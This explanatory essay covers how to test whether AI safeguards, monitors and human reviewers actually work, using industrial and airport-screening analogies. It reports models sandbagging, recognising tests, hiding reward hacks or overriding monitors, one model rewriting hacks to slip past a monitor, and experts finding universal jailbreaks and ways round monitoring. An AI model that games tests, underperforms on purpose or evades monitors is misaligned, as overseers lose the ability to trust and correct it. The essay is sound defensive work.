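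A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The company that installed and maintained the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and didn't fit it. After a test, workers could leave the lever down, or it could fall by itself.

The next test would not reveal the problem, because the tester would raise the lever and the alarm would sound. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive first issued in 2006, warned other sites that these switches could appear to work when tested but not work in normal use. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the maintenance tests at Buncefield indicated that the switch worked, but the operating staff disagreed.

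The control room screen also had a red emergency stop button that was meant to close all the tanks' valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and the maintenance company had never tested it. Several supervisors didn't know that it did nothing.

### Putting normal protection back

Suppose engineers give an AI service a "test mode" setting that sends a request to the input filter and reports the verdict. The filter might block every test request while ordinary requests go straight to the model. The test should therefore end with an ordinary request, sent with no test settings after the engineers have restored the normal configuration.

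A well-chosen order of steps can also show that protection has returned. Rosa suggested this sequence for a reactor breaker:

1. Remove the shunt coil's fuse and operate the manual switch. Only the undervoltage device can open the breaker.
2. Replace the fuse, reset the breaker and power only the shunt coil with a separate test switch. The breaker should open again.

The second step fails if somebody has forgotten the fuse. The company could test its filters the same way by switching off the output filter while it tests the input filter, then switching the output filter back on and testing it last.

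Removing the dangerous setting is better still. After the explosion, the maker of the Buncefield switch added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal. The company could leave any "skip filter" option out of the software it releases, and keep it only in a separate version that the router never sends users to.

### Ten breakages at the hypothetical service

The company can now measure how many faults its start-up test would catch. Engineers break one thing at a time in a spare copy of the service that has no users, and run the whole test after each change. In this example, the filters use a separate rule to recognise the markers, so the classifier doesn't need to detect them.

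| Breakage | 14 markers | 50 harmful items | 50 harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody removes the input filter from the rating tool | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 2. The input filter's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 3. The input filter loads an empty model file and scores everything zero | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 4. The output filter finds a match, but the server ignores the result | Caught | Caught | Missed |
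| 5. A flag on contractors' requests switches off the monitor | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 6. The exemption list covers a whole university instead of one laboratory | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 7. The input filter blocks requests but stops writing to the log | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 8. The input filter crashes, and the server treats its silence as a block | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 9. Engineers retrain the input filter without one category of harm | Missed | Caught | Missed |
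| 10. The output filter reads only the first part of a streamed reply | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The threshold error shows up because at least three of the subtler items score between 0.5 and 0.9, and the company allows only two misses. The harmful items don't reveal the streaming fault because each test answer is recognisably harmful from its first sentence, but the markers do because the company puts them late in the reply.

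The whole test catches eight of the ten breakages. Number 8, a filter that blocks everything, is a nuisance rather than a danger, so test coverage should leave it out. Of the nine dangerous faults, the markers alone catch four (44%) and the whole test catches seven (78%), while the company had guessed 60% and 90%. By the earlier formula, the measured figures mean the safeguard is dead about 1.4% of the time instead of 0.65%, assuming that the quarterly examination finds the faults the test misses.

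Both missed faults are easy to catch. Catching the faulty exemption requires the extra test account described earlier, at the same university but outside the laboratory. The test misses the logging fault because it checks only whether a request reached the stand-in model. It should also check whether the filter recorded the block.

After these changes, the test would catch all nine dangerous faults, but it could still miss others. Even if the nine were a random sample, the test could miss up to 28% of all possible faults, by the same 95% bound as before. The sample wasn't random, because the engineers chose faults they could think of.

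The simple percentage also gives every fault the same weight, however common it is. Suppose mistakes in the exemption list cause 40% of the company's real failures, and the other eight dangerous faults share the remaining 60% equally. The original test's coverage would then be only 52.5%. The company should add every real failure to the list and give more weight to the kinds that keep happening. Someone other than the test's writers should also add breakages, without telling them in advance.

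Engineers also need to break the test program deliberately. They can stop it halfway through, replace a marker with ordinary text, or give the router an expired permit. The routes should stay closed each time. If the company tries one of the ten breakages on a spare copy at each release, it will finish the list in a little over three weeks.

### When the model refuses anyway

The model's own refusals can hide a filter failure, much as the shunt coils hid the failure of the undervoltage devices. Suppose the company tests its input filter with 20 harmful requests, uses the real model instead of a stand-in, and counts any refusal as a block. If the filter misses 5% of such requests, the model answers 2%, and the two fail independently, then together they let through 0.1%.

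If the filter stops working, the figure rises 20-fold, to 2%, but the model still refuses most of the test requests. With the filter off, the service has a 67% chance of stopping all 20 requests, and a 99.3% chance of passing the test if the company allows two misses.

The company can tell the filter and the model apart in several ways:

- **Use the stand-in model.** It never refuses.
- **Send a harmless marker.** A request to repeat a random string gives an ordinary model no reason to refuse. If the string comes back, the filter didn't block it.
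- **Check whether the model ran.** An input filter should stop a request before the model produces any text. If the model server has a record of the request, the filter let it through, even if the model then refused.
- **Check the response code.** It should be the filter's own, as the written expectation specifies.

The model's own account of which safeguard stopped the request is poor evidence, since it may not have access to that information.

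The filters can also hide a fault in the model, such as a version that refuses fewer harmful requests. To test refusals, the company has to turn off the filters on an isolated copy, send the harmful requests to the model and check whether it refuses them. It should then delete that copy instead of returning it to service, so nobody has to remember to turn the filters back on.

### Who should check

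The people who built a self-test may not think of the ways it could fail, and they have little reason to show that it fails. For cryptographic modules, the US government relies on accredited outside laboratories to check the evidence. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* sorts this evidence into documents, source code and the results of running the module. A laboratory can therefore confirm in the code that a failed self-test leads to an error, and may also run the module to see this happen.

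Some developers prepare a deliberate failure for validation. In *FIPS POST induced failure in OpenSSL3.0.0 for FIPS 140-2 compliance*, Sandu asked other OpenSSL users how best to make the start-up test fail. One developer's question doesn't establish what every laboratory requires, but a deliberate failure would be good evidence that the self-test can fail.

Audits that rely on documents are much weaker. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, Buncefield's independent audits checked whether a safety system was in place, but not whether people used it or whether it worked. An auditor reading Anthropic's documents in 2025 would have found a careful procedure for exempting users from the biology classifiers. The auditor would have discovered the contractors exempted by accident only by sending a request from one of their accounts.

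Illinois's SB 315 will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A duty to hold an audit doesn't by itself require the auditor to watch a safeguard block anything. We don't yet know how much the first auditors will rely on documents.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to asking for evidence that safeguards work. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess whether the safeguards they rely on work as planned and whether someone could bypass or disable them. But the code doesn't require developers to test every route or deliberately break a safeguard. A developer could test a classifier thoroughly before release and still overlook an internal tool on which the classifier never runs.

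An auditor could close much of this gap in an afternoon by choosing a few breakages and watching whether the routes stay closed. If the test misses two of the nine dangerous faults, three chosen at random have a 58% chance of including at least one that it misses, and five have an 83% chance. The auditor should choose the breakages on the day and add at least one that isn't on the company's list.

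## Injecting test attacks into live monitoring

Some safeguards raise an alert instead of blocking a request, and they work only if a person or another model reads the alert and acts on it. A start-up test that checks only whether the alert is raised leaves that response untested. The operator can test the response by hiding staged attacks among the real cases that reviewers handle.

Suppose the hypothetical company's monitor refuses clearly harmful tool calls by itself. When a series of calls looks suspicious but no single call is clearly harmful, it alerts a reviewer, who can suspend the session. It sends about 60 of these alerts a day. For each injected attack, the company should record:

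- whether the monitor raised an alert
- whether the alert arrived in the reviewer's queue
- whether the reviewer suspended the session
- how much time passed between the first suspicious call and the suspension.

Suppose the monitor flags 95% of attacks and 98% of those alerts reach the reviewer. The reviewer recognises 80% of the attacks that reach them and acts soon enough on 90% of those they recognise. The company then stops 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 67% of attacks, although a test of the monitor alone would give 95%.

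Average response times can mislead because they leave out attacks that nobody notices. If reviewers suspend three sessions after 5, 8 and 11 minutes and never notice a fourth, the average still looks excellent at 8 minutes. It's better to report the share of attacks stopped within a limit such as 30 minutes, which here is 75%.

### Fictional weapons in images of real bags

Many airports test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection, which adds fictional weapons to the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) examined one such system in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* It works like this:

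1. The software picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat.
2. It chooses a position and an angle for the weapon in the image of a real bag.
3. It merges the two images, adjusting the weapon's colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap it.
4. The screener looks at the result and decides whether the bag contains a threat.
5. The software records a hit or a miss. If the screener reported the weapon, a message explains that it was fictional.

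The hit rate is the share of fictional weapons that screeners report. At the European airport in the study, it averaged 88%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work. The hit rate leaves out false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would score 100%. So an AI company should also count how often its reviewers suspend harmless sessions.

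The images also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the software added a weapon to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it added one to a bag.

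Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons the screeners would find. But screeners with higher hit rates do better in certification tests, which suggests that the hit rate is useful for comparing them. The study covered one airport and an older type of X-ray machine that shows a bag from a single angle. The raters rarely see real bombs, so they may not have noticed every flaw in the images.

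Some airports test screeners with complete images of a bag and weapon, made and checked in advance. This works only where the screener can't see the actual bag, which wouldn't match the image. An AI company's reviewers see every session only on a screen, so the company can write a whole test session in advance and have a colleague check that it looks real.

### Why people miss rare targets

People who search for something rare are more likely to miss it when it appears. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for targets in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

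The same thing happens to experts at work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes how researchers injected 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the hospital's normal screening had missed 30% of the same cancers. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on the second reading, which may have changed how they worked.

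Two quantities determine how well a searcher does. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the searcher can tell targets from harmless items. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the searcher wants before reporting a target. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

hit rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

For example, a searcher with *d′* = 2.56 and *c* = 0 misses 10% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless items. If *c* rises to 0.8, which is like raising a filter's threshold, the same searcher misses about 32% and raises false alarms on 2%.

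This seems to be what happens when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in the criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. The true rise may be somewhat smaller, because the biggest effects tended to come from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

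Lapses of attention are another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and argue that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If so, shorter shifts and more breaks would be part of the remedy, and an operator can try them without knowing which explanation is right.

The company's real attacks are much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. If one arrives each month among 1,800 alerts, attacks make up 0.06% of what the reviewer reads. Most of the studies Caruso and colleagues combined used rates of 2% to 5%. The closest evidence comes from millions of trials in a baggage-screening game, which Mitroff and Biggs analysed in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less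 than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because the rarest items were harder to see.

### Whether injected targets improve detection

If people miss targets because targets are rare, adding fake ones might help. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were common only in the fourth set. The screeners were better at detecting them there, and the improvement lasted into the fifth set, where weapons were rare again.

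*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested spreading the extra targets through the work instead. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T improved detection in the original 250 without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%.

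But injecting targets only helped people find more of the same kind. In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and the 67 students whose extra targets were all one letter got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had been seeing most often. A company that injects only emails containing private data may therefore train its reviewers to find those without improving their detection of destructive code.

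The company also shouldn't expect four injected attacks a day to produce the same benefit, because they would make up about 6% of the reviewer's alerts, while the extra displays in the first experiment made up 17%. If better detection is the main aim, a second reviewer may be just as good a use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. But injection measures how often both reviewers miss an attack, which adding a second reviewer doesn't do.

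Caruso and colleagues found that telling searchers after every item whether they were right increased the effect of rarity, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. The company can tell reviewers the result of each injected attack without sending a "correct, harmless" message after every ordinary alert.

### Carrying a test item through the checkpoint

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a physical test item, such as a fake bomb, through security without telling the staff. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers for the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

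*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners and compares it with laboratory results. That comparison is doubtful because the covert tests behind that figure covered the whole checkpoint, not just the reading of X-ray images. In one test, the tester set off an alarm, and the officer who patted him down still missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

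The covert testers also knew the checkpoints' procedures and could choose where to hide things, which the projection software can't do. An average 88% hit rate on fictional weapons and a 96% failure rate in covert tests can therefore both be correct.

| Does the test cover... | Threat image projection | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the machine's image shows the item? | No, the software adds the weapon afterwards | Yes, if the item is in a bag |
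| Whether the screener notices it? | Yes | Yes, if the item is in a bag |
| Whether staff find it when they search the bag? | No | Yes, if the screener sends the bag for a search |
| Body scanners and pat-downs? | No | Yes, if the tester wears the item |
| Changes in one screener's performance? | Yes | Rarely, because there are too few attempts |

An AI company can use both methods. Putting a prepared alert into the reviewer's queue takes little enough effort to do every day, but it tests only the reviewer. In a covert test, a staff member stages an attack from an ordinary account to test whether the monitor detects it, the alert arrives and somebody responds. A weekly covert test would check the connections between these steps, which prepared alerts skip.

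### How Anthropic tested its monitors

Anthropic has tested parts of its monitoring with known examples of misconduct. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic uses monitors during this training to look for reward hacks, which are attempts that earn the reward without doing the task properly.

Anthropic tested a key component of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated each as a severe issue if it had appeared in training. The misses included hacks in which the model completed only the graded part of a task. The component also reliably detected several datasets that earlier researchers had used to show how narrow bad training can cause wider misbehaviour.

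Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, they all still counted as severe issues. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

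The first version of the report, which Anthropic published on 7 April, gave the impression that these tests covered the whole monitoring system. Three days later, the company corrected it to say that the tests covered only one key component. This matters because, as with filters, the steps around a component can fail while the component itself works. Anthropic also ran the component on prepared datasets instead of inserting the examples into live training, so the 90% doesn't show how many hacks would have led somebody to act.

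Anthropic did inject attacks into live traffic to test a different monitor, which reviews how its employees' AI agents behave. The monitor's first stage flags suspicious transcripts. The second discards about 95% of these and escalates summaries of the rest, about 30 a week, to a researcher. Anthropic took five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people had staged attacks, and added them to a day's traffic. The second stage escalated four of the five.

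One miss in five tests is compatible with losing up to 66% of such attacks. In two later evaluations described by thezvi, the second stage discarded most of the true alarms. Anthropic said in April that it regularly changed the second stage's filters without measuring how many attacks the new version would miss. It could measure this by injecting the same few dozen transcripts after every change.

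Real incidents were also missed at this stage. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first stage flagged both cases, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably gave priority to more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company had not evaluated how well its staff investigate and fix the problems that do reach them.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks looking for ways around the same monitoring. The staff member's best strategy escaped detection almost every time. Injecting ordinary attacks would not have revealed this weakness, because they don't use that strategy.

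Known incidents can also serve as test items. After finding four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known cases again and no others as serious. This shows that the two stages worked together, but four successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and the people who designed the search already knew what those cases looked like.

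A language-model reviewer needs injected attacks too, because it can miss an attack in a long transcript. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reasons before answering caught 87% of attacks shown alone and 32% when a great deal of harmless text surrounded them. Anthropic points out that its live monitor reads each transcript many times, so the test was harsher than normal use. Even so, injected sessions should be as long as real ones.

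### Handling live test items safely

The company needs to know which attacks are its own without revealing this to reviewers. Before each injection, the test program can write the session's number and a fingerprint of its contents to a register that reviewers can't open. The session itself should contain no clues that it is a test, such as an account created that morning or a customer name that appears in every test. The company can occasionally ask reviewers to guess which of their recent alerts were tests. If they guess much better than chance, their catch rate is probably a poor measure of how well they catch real attacks.

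A staged attack must stay harmless even if every safeguard misses it. The company can reuse the mailbox and disposable machine from its start-up test, and any private data in the attack should be invented. The response can also do harm, because a reviewer who believes an attack is real may suspend a genuine customer's account or call the police. The company should therefore give a duty officer access to the register and require them to check it before any response affects an outsider.

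Once the reviewer decides or the time limit passes, the software can reveal that the attack was a test and undo any suspension. An attacker might claim to be part of a test, so staff should treat a session as a test only if its number and contents match an entry made beforehand.

The company then has to remove the tests from its records. With one real attack a month and four injected ones a day, about 99% of the attacks in its raw statistics would be tests. A manager who didn't know this might report a huge rise in attacks, and an automatic rule might tighten the monitor's threshold in response. The engineers should also keep the injected sessions and the reviewers' verdicts on them out of the monitor's training data, as with the start-up items.

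### Four injected attacks a day

Suppose the company puts four prepared alerts a day into a reviewer's queue, and the reviewer normally catches 80% of them. One day that rate falls to 50%, perhaps because the number of ordinary alerts has doubled. The company wants to notice the drop soon without raising many false alarms about a reviewer who still catches 80%.

It can set a limit on misses over a fixed period. The chances below come from the same binomial formula as the pass marks for the start-up test.

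| Period | Injected attacks | Misses that trigger a check | Chance of a check at 80% | Chance of a check at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 3 or more | 2.7% | 31% |
| 3 days | 12 | 6 or more | 1.9% | 61% |
| 5 days | 20 | 8 or more | 3.2% | 87% |
| 7 days | 28 | 10 or more | 3.9% | 96% |

The company therefore needs seven days to detect the fall with less than a 5% chance of a mistake in either direction. If it counts from Monday to Sunday and the fall comes on a Thursday, it may not notice until the end of the following week. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, would take about 200 injected attacks, or seven weeks.

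If four reviewers share the four daily attacks, the company still learns within a week that the team as a whole has got worse, but it needs four weeks to learn that one reviewer has. Doubling the injection rate would halve these times.

If the reviewer starts catching fewer injected attacks, the first check should be of the test itself. The latest attacks may have been harder than the earlier ones, or a software change may have hidden some of the evidence from the reviewer. Injecting a few of the older attacks again would help distinguish these causes from a real decline in the reviewer's performance.

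The company shouldn't inject exactly four test attacks every day, because a reviewer who had already found four would know that none of the day's remaining alerts were tests. It can choose the number and times at random, averaging four a day, and include nights, weekends and shift changes. It should also rotate the kinds of attack, since practice with one kind may not help with another.

An injected alert that nobody opens is more urgent than one that a reviewer wrongly dismisses, because it may mean that no one is on duty. If an alert stays unopened for 30 minutes, the software should call a second person. If that person doesn't answer, the company can switch off email, code and web search until someone does. This makes having a reviewer present a condition for running the service, just as the start-up test makes working filters a condition.

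### Reviewers' time and trust

Injected attacks take up time that reviewers could spend on real alerts. If each takes five minutes, four a day take 20 minutes, which seems worthwhile for knowing whether reviewers catch 80% of attacks or 50%. The extra work is harder to justify when reviewers see only a few cases. At Anthropic, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, according to ai.rud.is, so four injected ones a day would increase their work by more than half. One a day would add 14%, but a fall from 80% to 50% would then take four weeks to become clear instead of one.

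A test can also delay the response to a real attack that arrives at the same time. The company should stop injecting attacks while staff are dealing with a confirmed incident. It shouldn't stop just because the queue is long, since reviewers are most likely to miss something on busy days.

A more serious objection is that when 99% of the attacks reviewers find turn out to be tests, they may start to treat the next one as a test too. Hiding the tags helps only if reviewers follow the same steps every time and learn afterwards whether the attack was real. The company can check for this loss of trust by tracking response times, since reviewers who catch the attacks but take longer over them each month may have stopped believing they are real.

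Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. The company should tell them that it injects attacks, roughly how often, and what it does with the results. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect more realistic images to make screeners take their hit rates more seriously and find them more motivating.

The figures are also too noisy for automatic discipline. If ten reviewers each received four attacks a day and all of them stayed at 80%, the seven-day rule would still flag someone about 20 times a year. The company would do better to respond to a bad week by checking the reviewer's workload and offering more training.

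## What a passed self-test does not show

After its repairs, the hypothetical company's start-up test catches all nine dangerous breakages on its list, but a release that passes may still have a filter that an expert could get around in ten minutes.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the filter is disconnected and a 90% chance that an expert could beat it within a day. A disconnected filter almost never passes the test, so a pass brings the chance of disconnection close to zero. But the test doesn't include the expert's attack, so a filter that an expert can beat passes about as often as one that an expert can't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an expert could beat the filter stays at about 90%.

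### Attackers choose their own inputs

A filter can block almost all attacks of some kinds and still fail badly against another. Leong attacked a small classifier in three ways. Standard attack templates worked about 1% of the time. A language model that kept rewording 30 harmful prompts, using the classifier's score as feedback, got one through. But an automated search that used the classifier's internal calculations succeeded with 47 of 100 prompts. A test set made from only the first two would have made the classifier look nearly unbeatable.

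Translating a prompt can be enough to get it past a monitor. GPT-4o mini, used as a monitor, flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts in English but only 31 of them in Spanish.

The best evidence on real services comes from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models before and after release. Its researchers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found one for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

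The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely with the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI described one model that was about 30 times harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a more recent result for cyberattacks.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
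|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system | Biological | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
| Another, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| The model in Davies's example | Biological | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | The Decoder |

These times may understate the difficulty for an ordinary attacker. To test its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. UK AISI also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But only one person has to find a universal jailbreak for everyone else to be able to copy it.

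Developers report similar results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that government testers got past its early classifiers, and that one of their universal jailbreaks led the company to rework its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. By thezvi's reading of the August risk report, UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. That is a reason not to rely on a company's own search, however large. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. UK AISI still found some in every round of testing before the launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's documents.

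### How much better the defences have become

Developers can point to evidence that attacks are getting harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of such a gain can come from the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, explains that attackers built its fixed jailbreak sets to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. To check that Astra hadn't just learned the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacking program it had kept out of training.

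These tests also leave out OpenAI's separate classifiers, so the full service should be harder to beat.

A persistent attacker can get past a safeguard even if it blocks nearly every attempt. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the first rate and 330 at the second. That is a big improvement, but a program can make 330 attempts in an afternoon. In another set of tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series. This measures what a determined attacker can do better than the share of single requests that a filter blocks.

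Failed attempts also give the operator a chance to act. If it suspends an account after 20 blocked requests for weapons, an attacker who needs 330 attempts has to open about 17 accounts. A start-up test doesn't measure this protection.

Start-up tests can still help with attacks the company already knows about. OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks on new models to check that those attacks still fail. The company should keep its own list of jailbreaks it has fixed and rerun them at each release, separately from the 50 harmful items. A pass would show that the fixes are still in place, though a slightly different attack might work.

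A repaired safeguard also needs to be evaluated. After UK AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. If testing can't keep up, a developer can delay a release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can catch up.

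### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. During the test, which takes place in a laboratory, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

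The laboratory measurements were correct, and repeating them would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

The company's self-test has several features that could distinguish it from real use, much as a motionless steering wheel can distinguish a car's lab test from real driving. It always uses the same few accounts, its marker tests arrive every five minutes, and its staged emails all go to one mailbox.

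A fixed filter doesn't detect tests and change its behavior unless someone builds it to. It can be overfitted to the test items, but new items will reveal that. People could also cheat, as Volkswagen's engineers did. For example, a supplier that hosts a filter could add a rule that blocks everything from its customers' test accounts. New items sent from those accounts wouldn't expose the rule, but sending them from ordinary accounts at irregular times would, just as driving the cars on roads exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

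### Models that can recognise a test

A language model acting as a monitor can reason about whether a tool call is part of a test, even without being given a rule about tests.

UK AISI says that models can sometimes tell testing from real use, and that they can deliberately do worse on a test when told to, which it calls sandbagging. Some sandbag subtly enough to fool automated monitors. UK AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to, but its detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model with a more complex task.

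In a later case, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude only improved existing methods, and staff didn't find out until three days later, while reading its notebook. Thezvi thinks this technically counts as sandbagging, though a poorly specified task and Claude's reasonable doubts about the task may explain its behavior better than bad intentions.

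OpenAI's system card uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored instead of only about the task. Oversight gaming is more serious: the model acts on that reasoning and undermines the meaning of the test result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, when told to evade oversight, could underperform in evaluations undetected and could sometimes get past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. thezvi found a related example in Anthropic's report, where the model was not told to evade oversight. An experimental model that had learned to cheat for rewards often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor when told that someone would check for cheating.

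Anthropic argues that awareness of tests only partly undermines its assessments of its models. Thezvi objects that this awareness matters much more if a model really is dangerous, because that model has the most reason to behave well when watched. A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a monitor would deliberately let attacks through, and that such a monitor behaves well only when it recognises a test. A pass lowers that chance to 0.05% if such a monitor recognises 5% of tests, but only to 0.8% if it recognises 80%.

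This evidence is about models under evaluation, and it may not apply to a small monitor that sees one tool call at a time. I think the company's monitor is unlikely to deceive deliberately, but the test could still mislead without it. The monitor might correctly judge an email to the company's own mailbox harmless and allow it, which would count as a miss. Or it might block the email because it looks staged, then allow a real one that looks ordinary.

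To check for either problem, the company can take real tool calls from staff accounts and change one detail, such as the recipient, so that each call breaks the policy. Suppose the monitor blocks 48 of 50 ordinary test items but only 38 of 50 equally harmful disguised ones. A gap that large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

Even a monitor that can recognise a self-test must receive the test request to block it, so this ability doesn't weaken the evidence that a working monitor is connected.

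### What Leong's canaries tested

Attackers may recognise canaries too. Leong uses the word for two different things, and neither is a harmless input that a safeguard must block.

A second classifier can catch attacks that the main classifier misses. The system raises an alarm if the main classifier rates a request as safe and the second gives it a very different score. Llama Guard, used as the second classifier, exposed 37 of 49 attack prompts that the main classifier had rated as safe. When Leong replaced the attack text with random text of the same length, the alarm went off for only 6 of the 49.

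An attacker who knows about the second classifier can try to fool both. In a separate experiment, Leong gave the attacker full access to two related classifiers, and 11 of 20 prompts ended up with a safe score from both. Some of those 11 already had a safe score from one classifier before the attack. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had originally scored as harmful, the attack succeeded with six. The samples are small, but they suggest that a second classifier is a much better defence when attackers can't study it.

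The other kind, which Leong calls a rotating probe, is a secret question placed in a session to check whether hidden instructions have taken control of the assistant. A probe might ask for the capital of Japan. The server picks the question by combining the session's number with a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't predict the question. A program then scores the answer.

Leong ran 1,950 sessions with three models. Some sessions had no attacker, and the others faced one of four. The first attacker ignored the probes, and the second behaved well whenever a message looked like a probe. The third was more cautious and behaved well after any short factual question. The fourth made the assistant reply "I need more context" instead of answering.

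| Model | False alarms in clean sessions | Probes recognised by the second and third attackers | Sessions in which the fourth attacker's phrase appeared without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 200 | 38.5% and 58% | 150 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 40% and 57% | 80 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 100 | 46% and 60% | 30 of 100, but mostly quoted while declining the instruction |

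One false alarm in 400 clean sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. The false-alarm rate was low partly because the scoring was lenient. An answer containing the expected word scored 1, a refusal 0.2 and an empty reply 0. Anything else scored 0.7, and the alarm went off only below 0.5, so a wrong answer could not trigger it.

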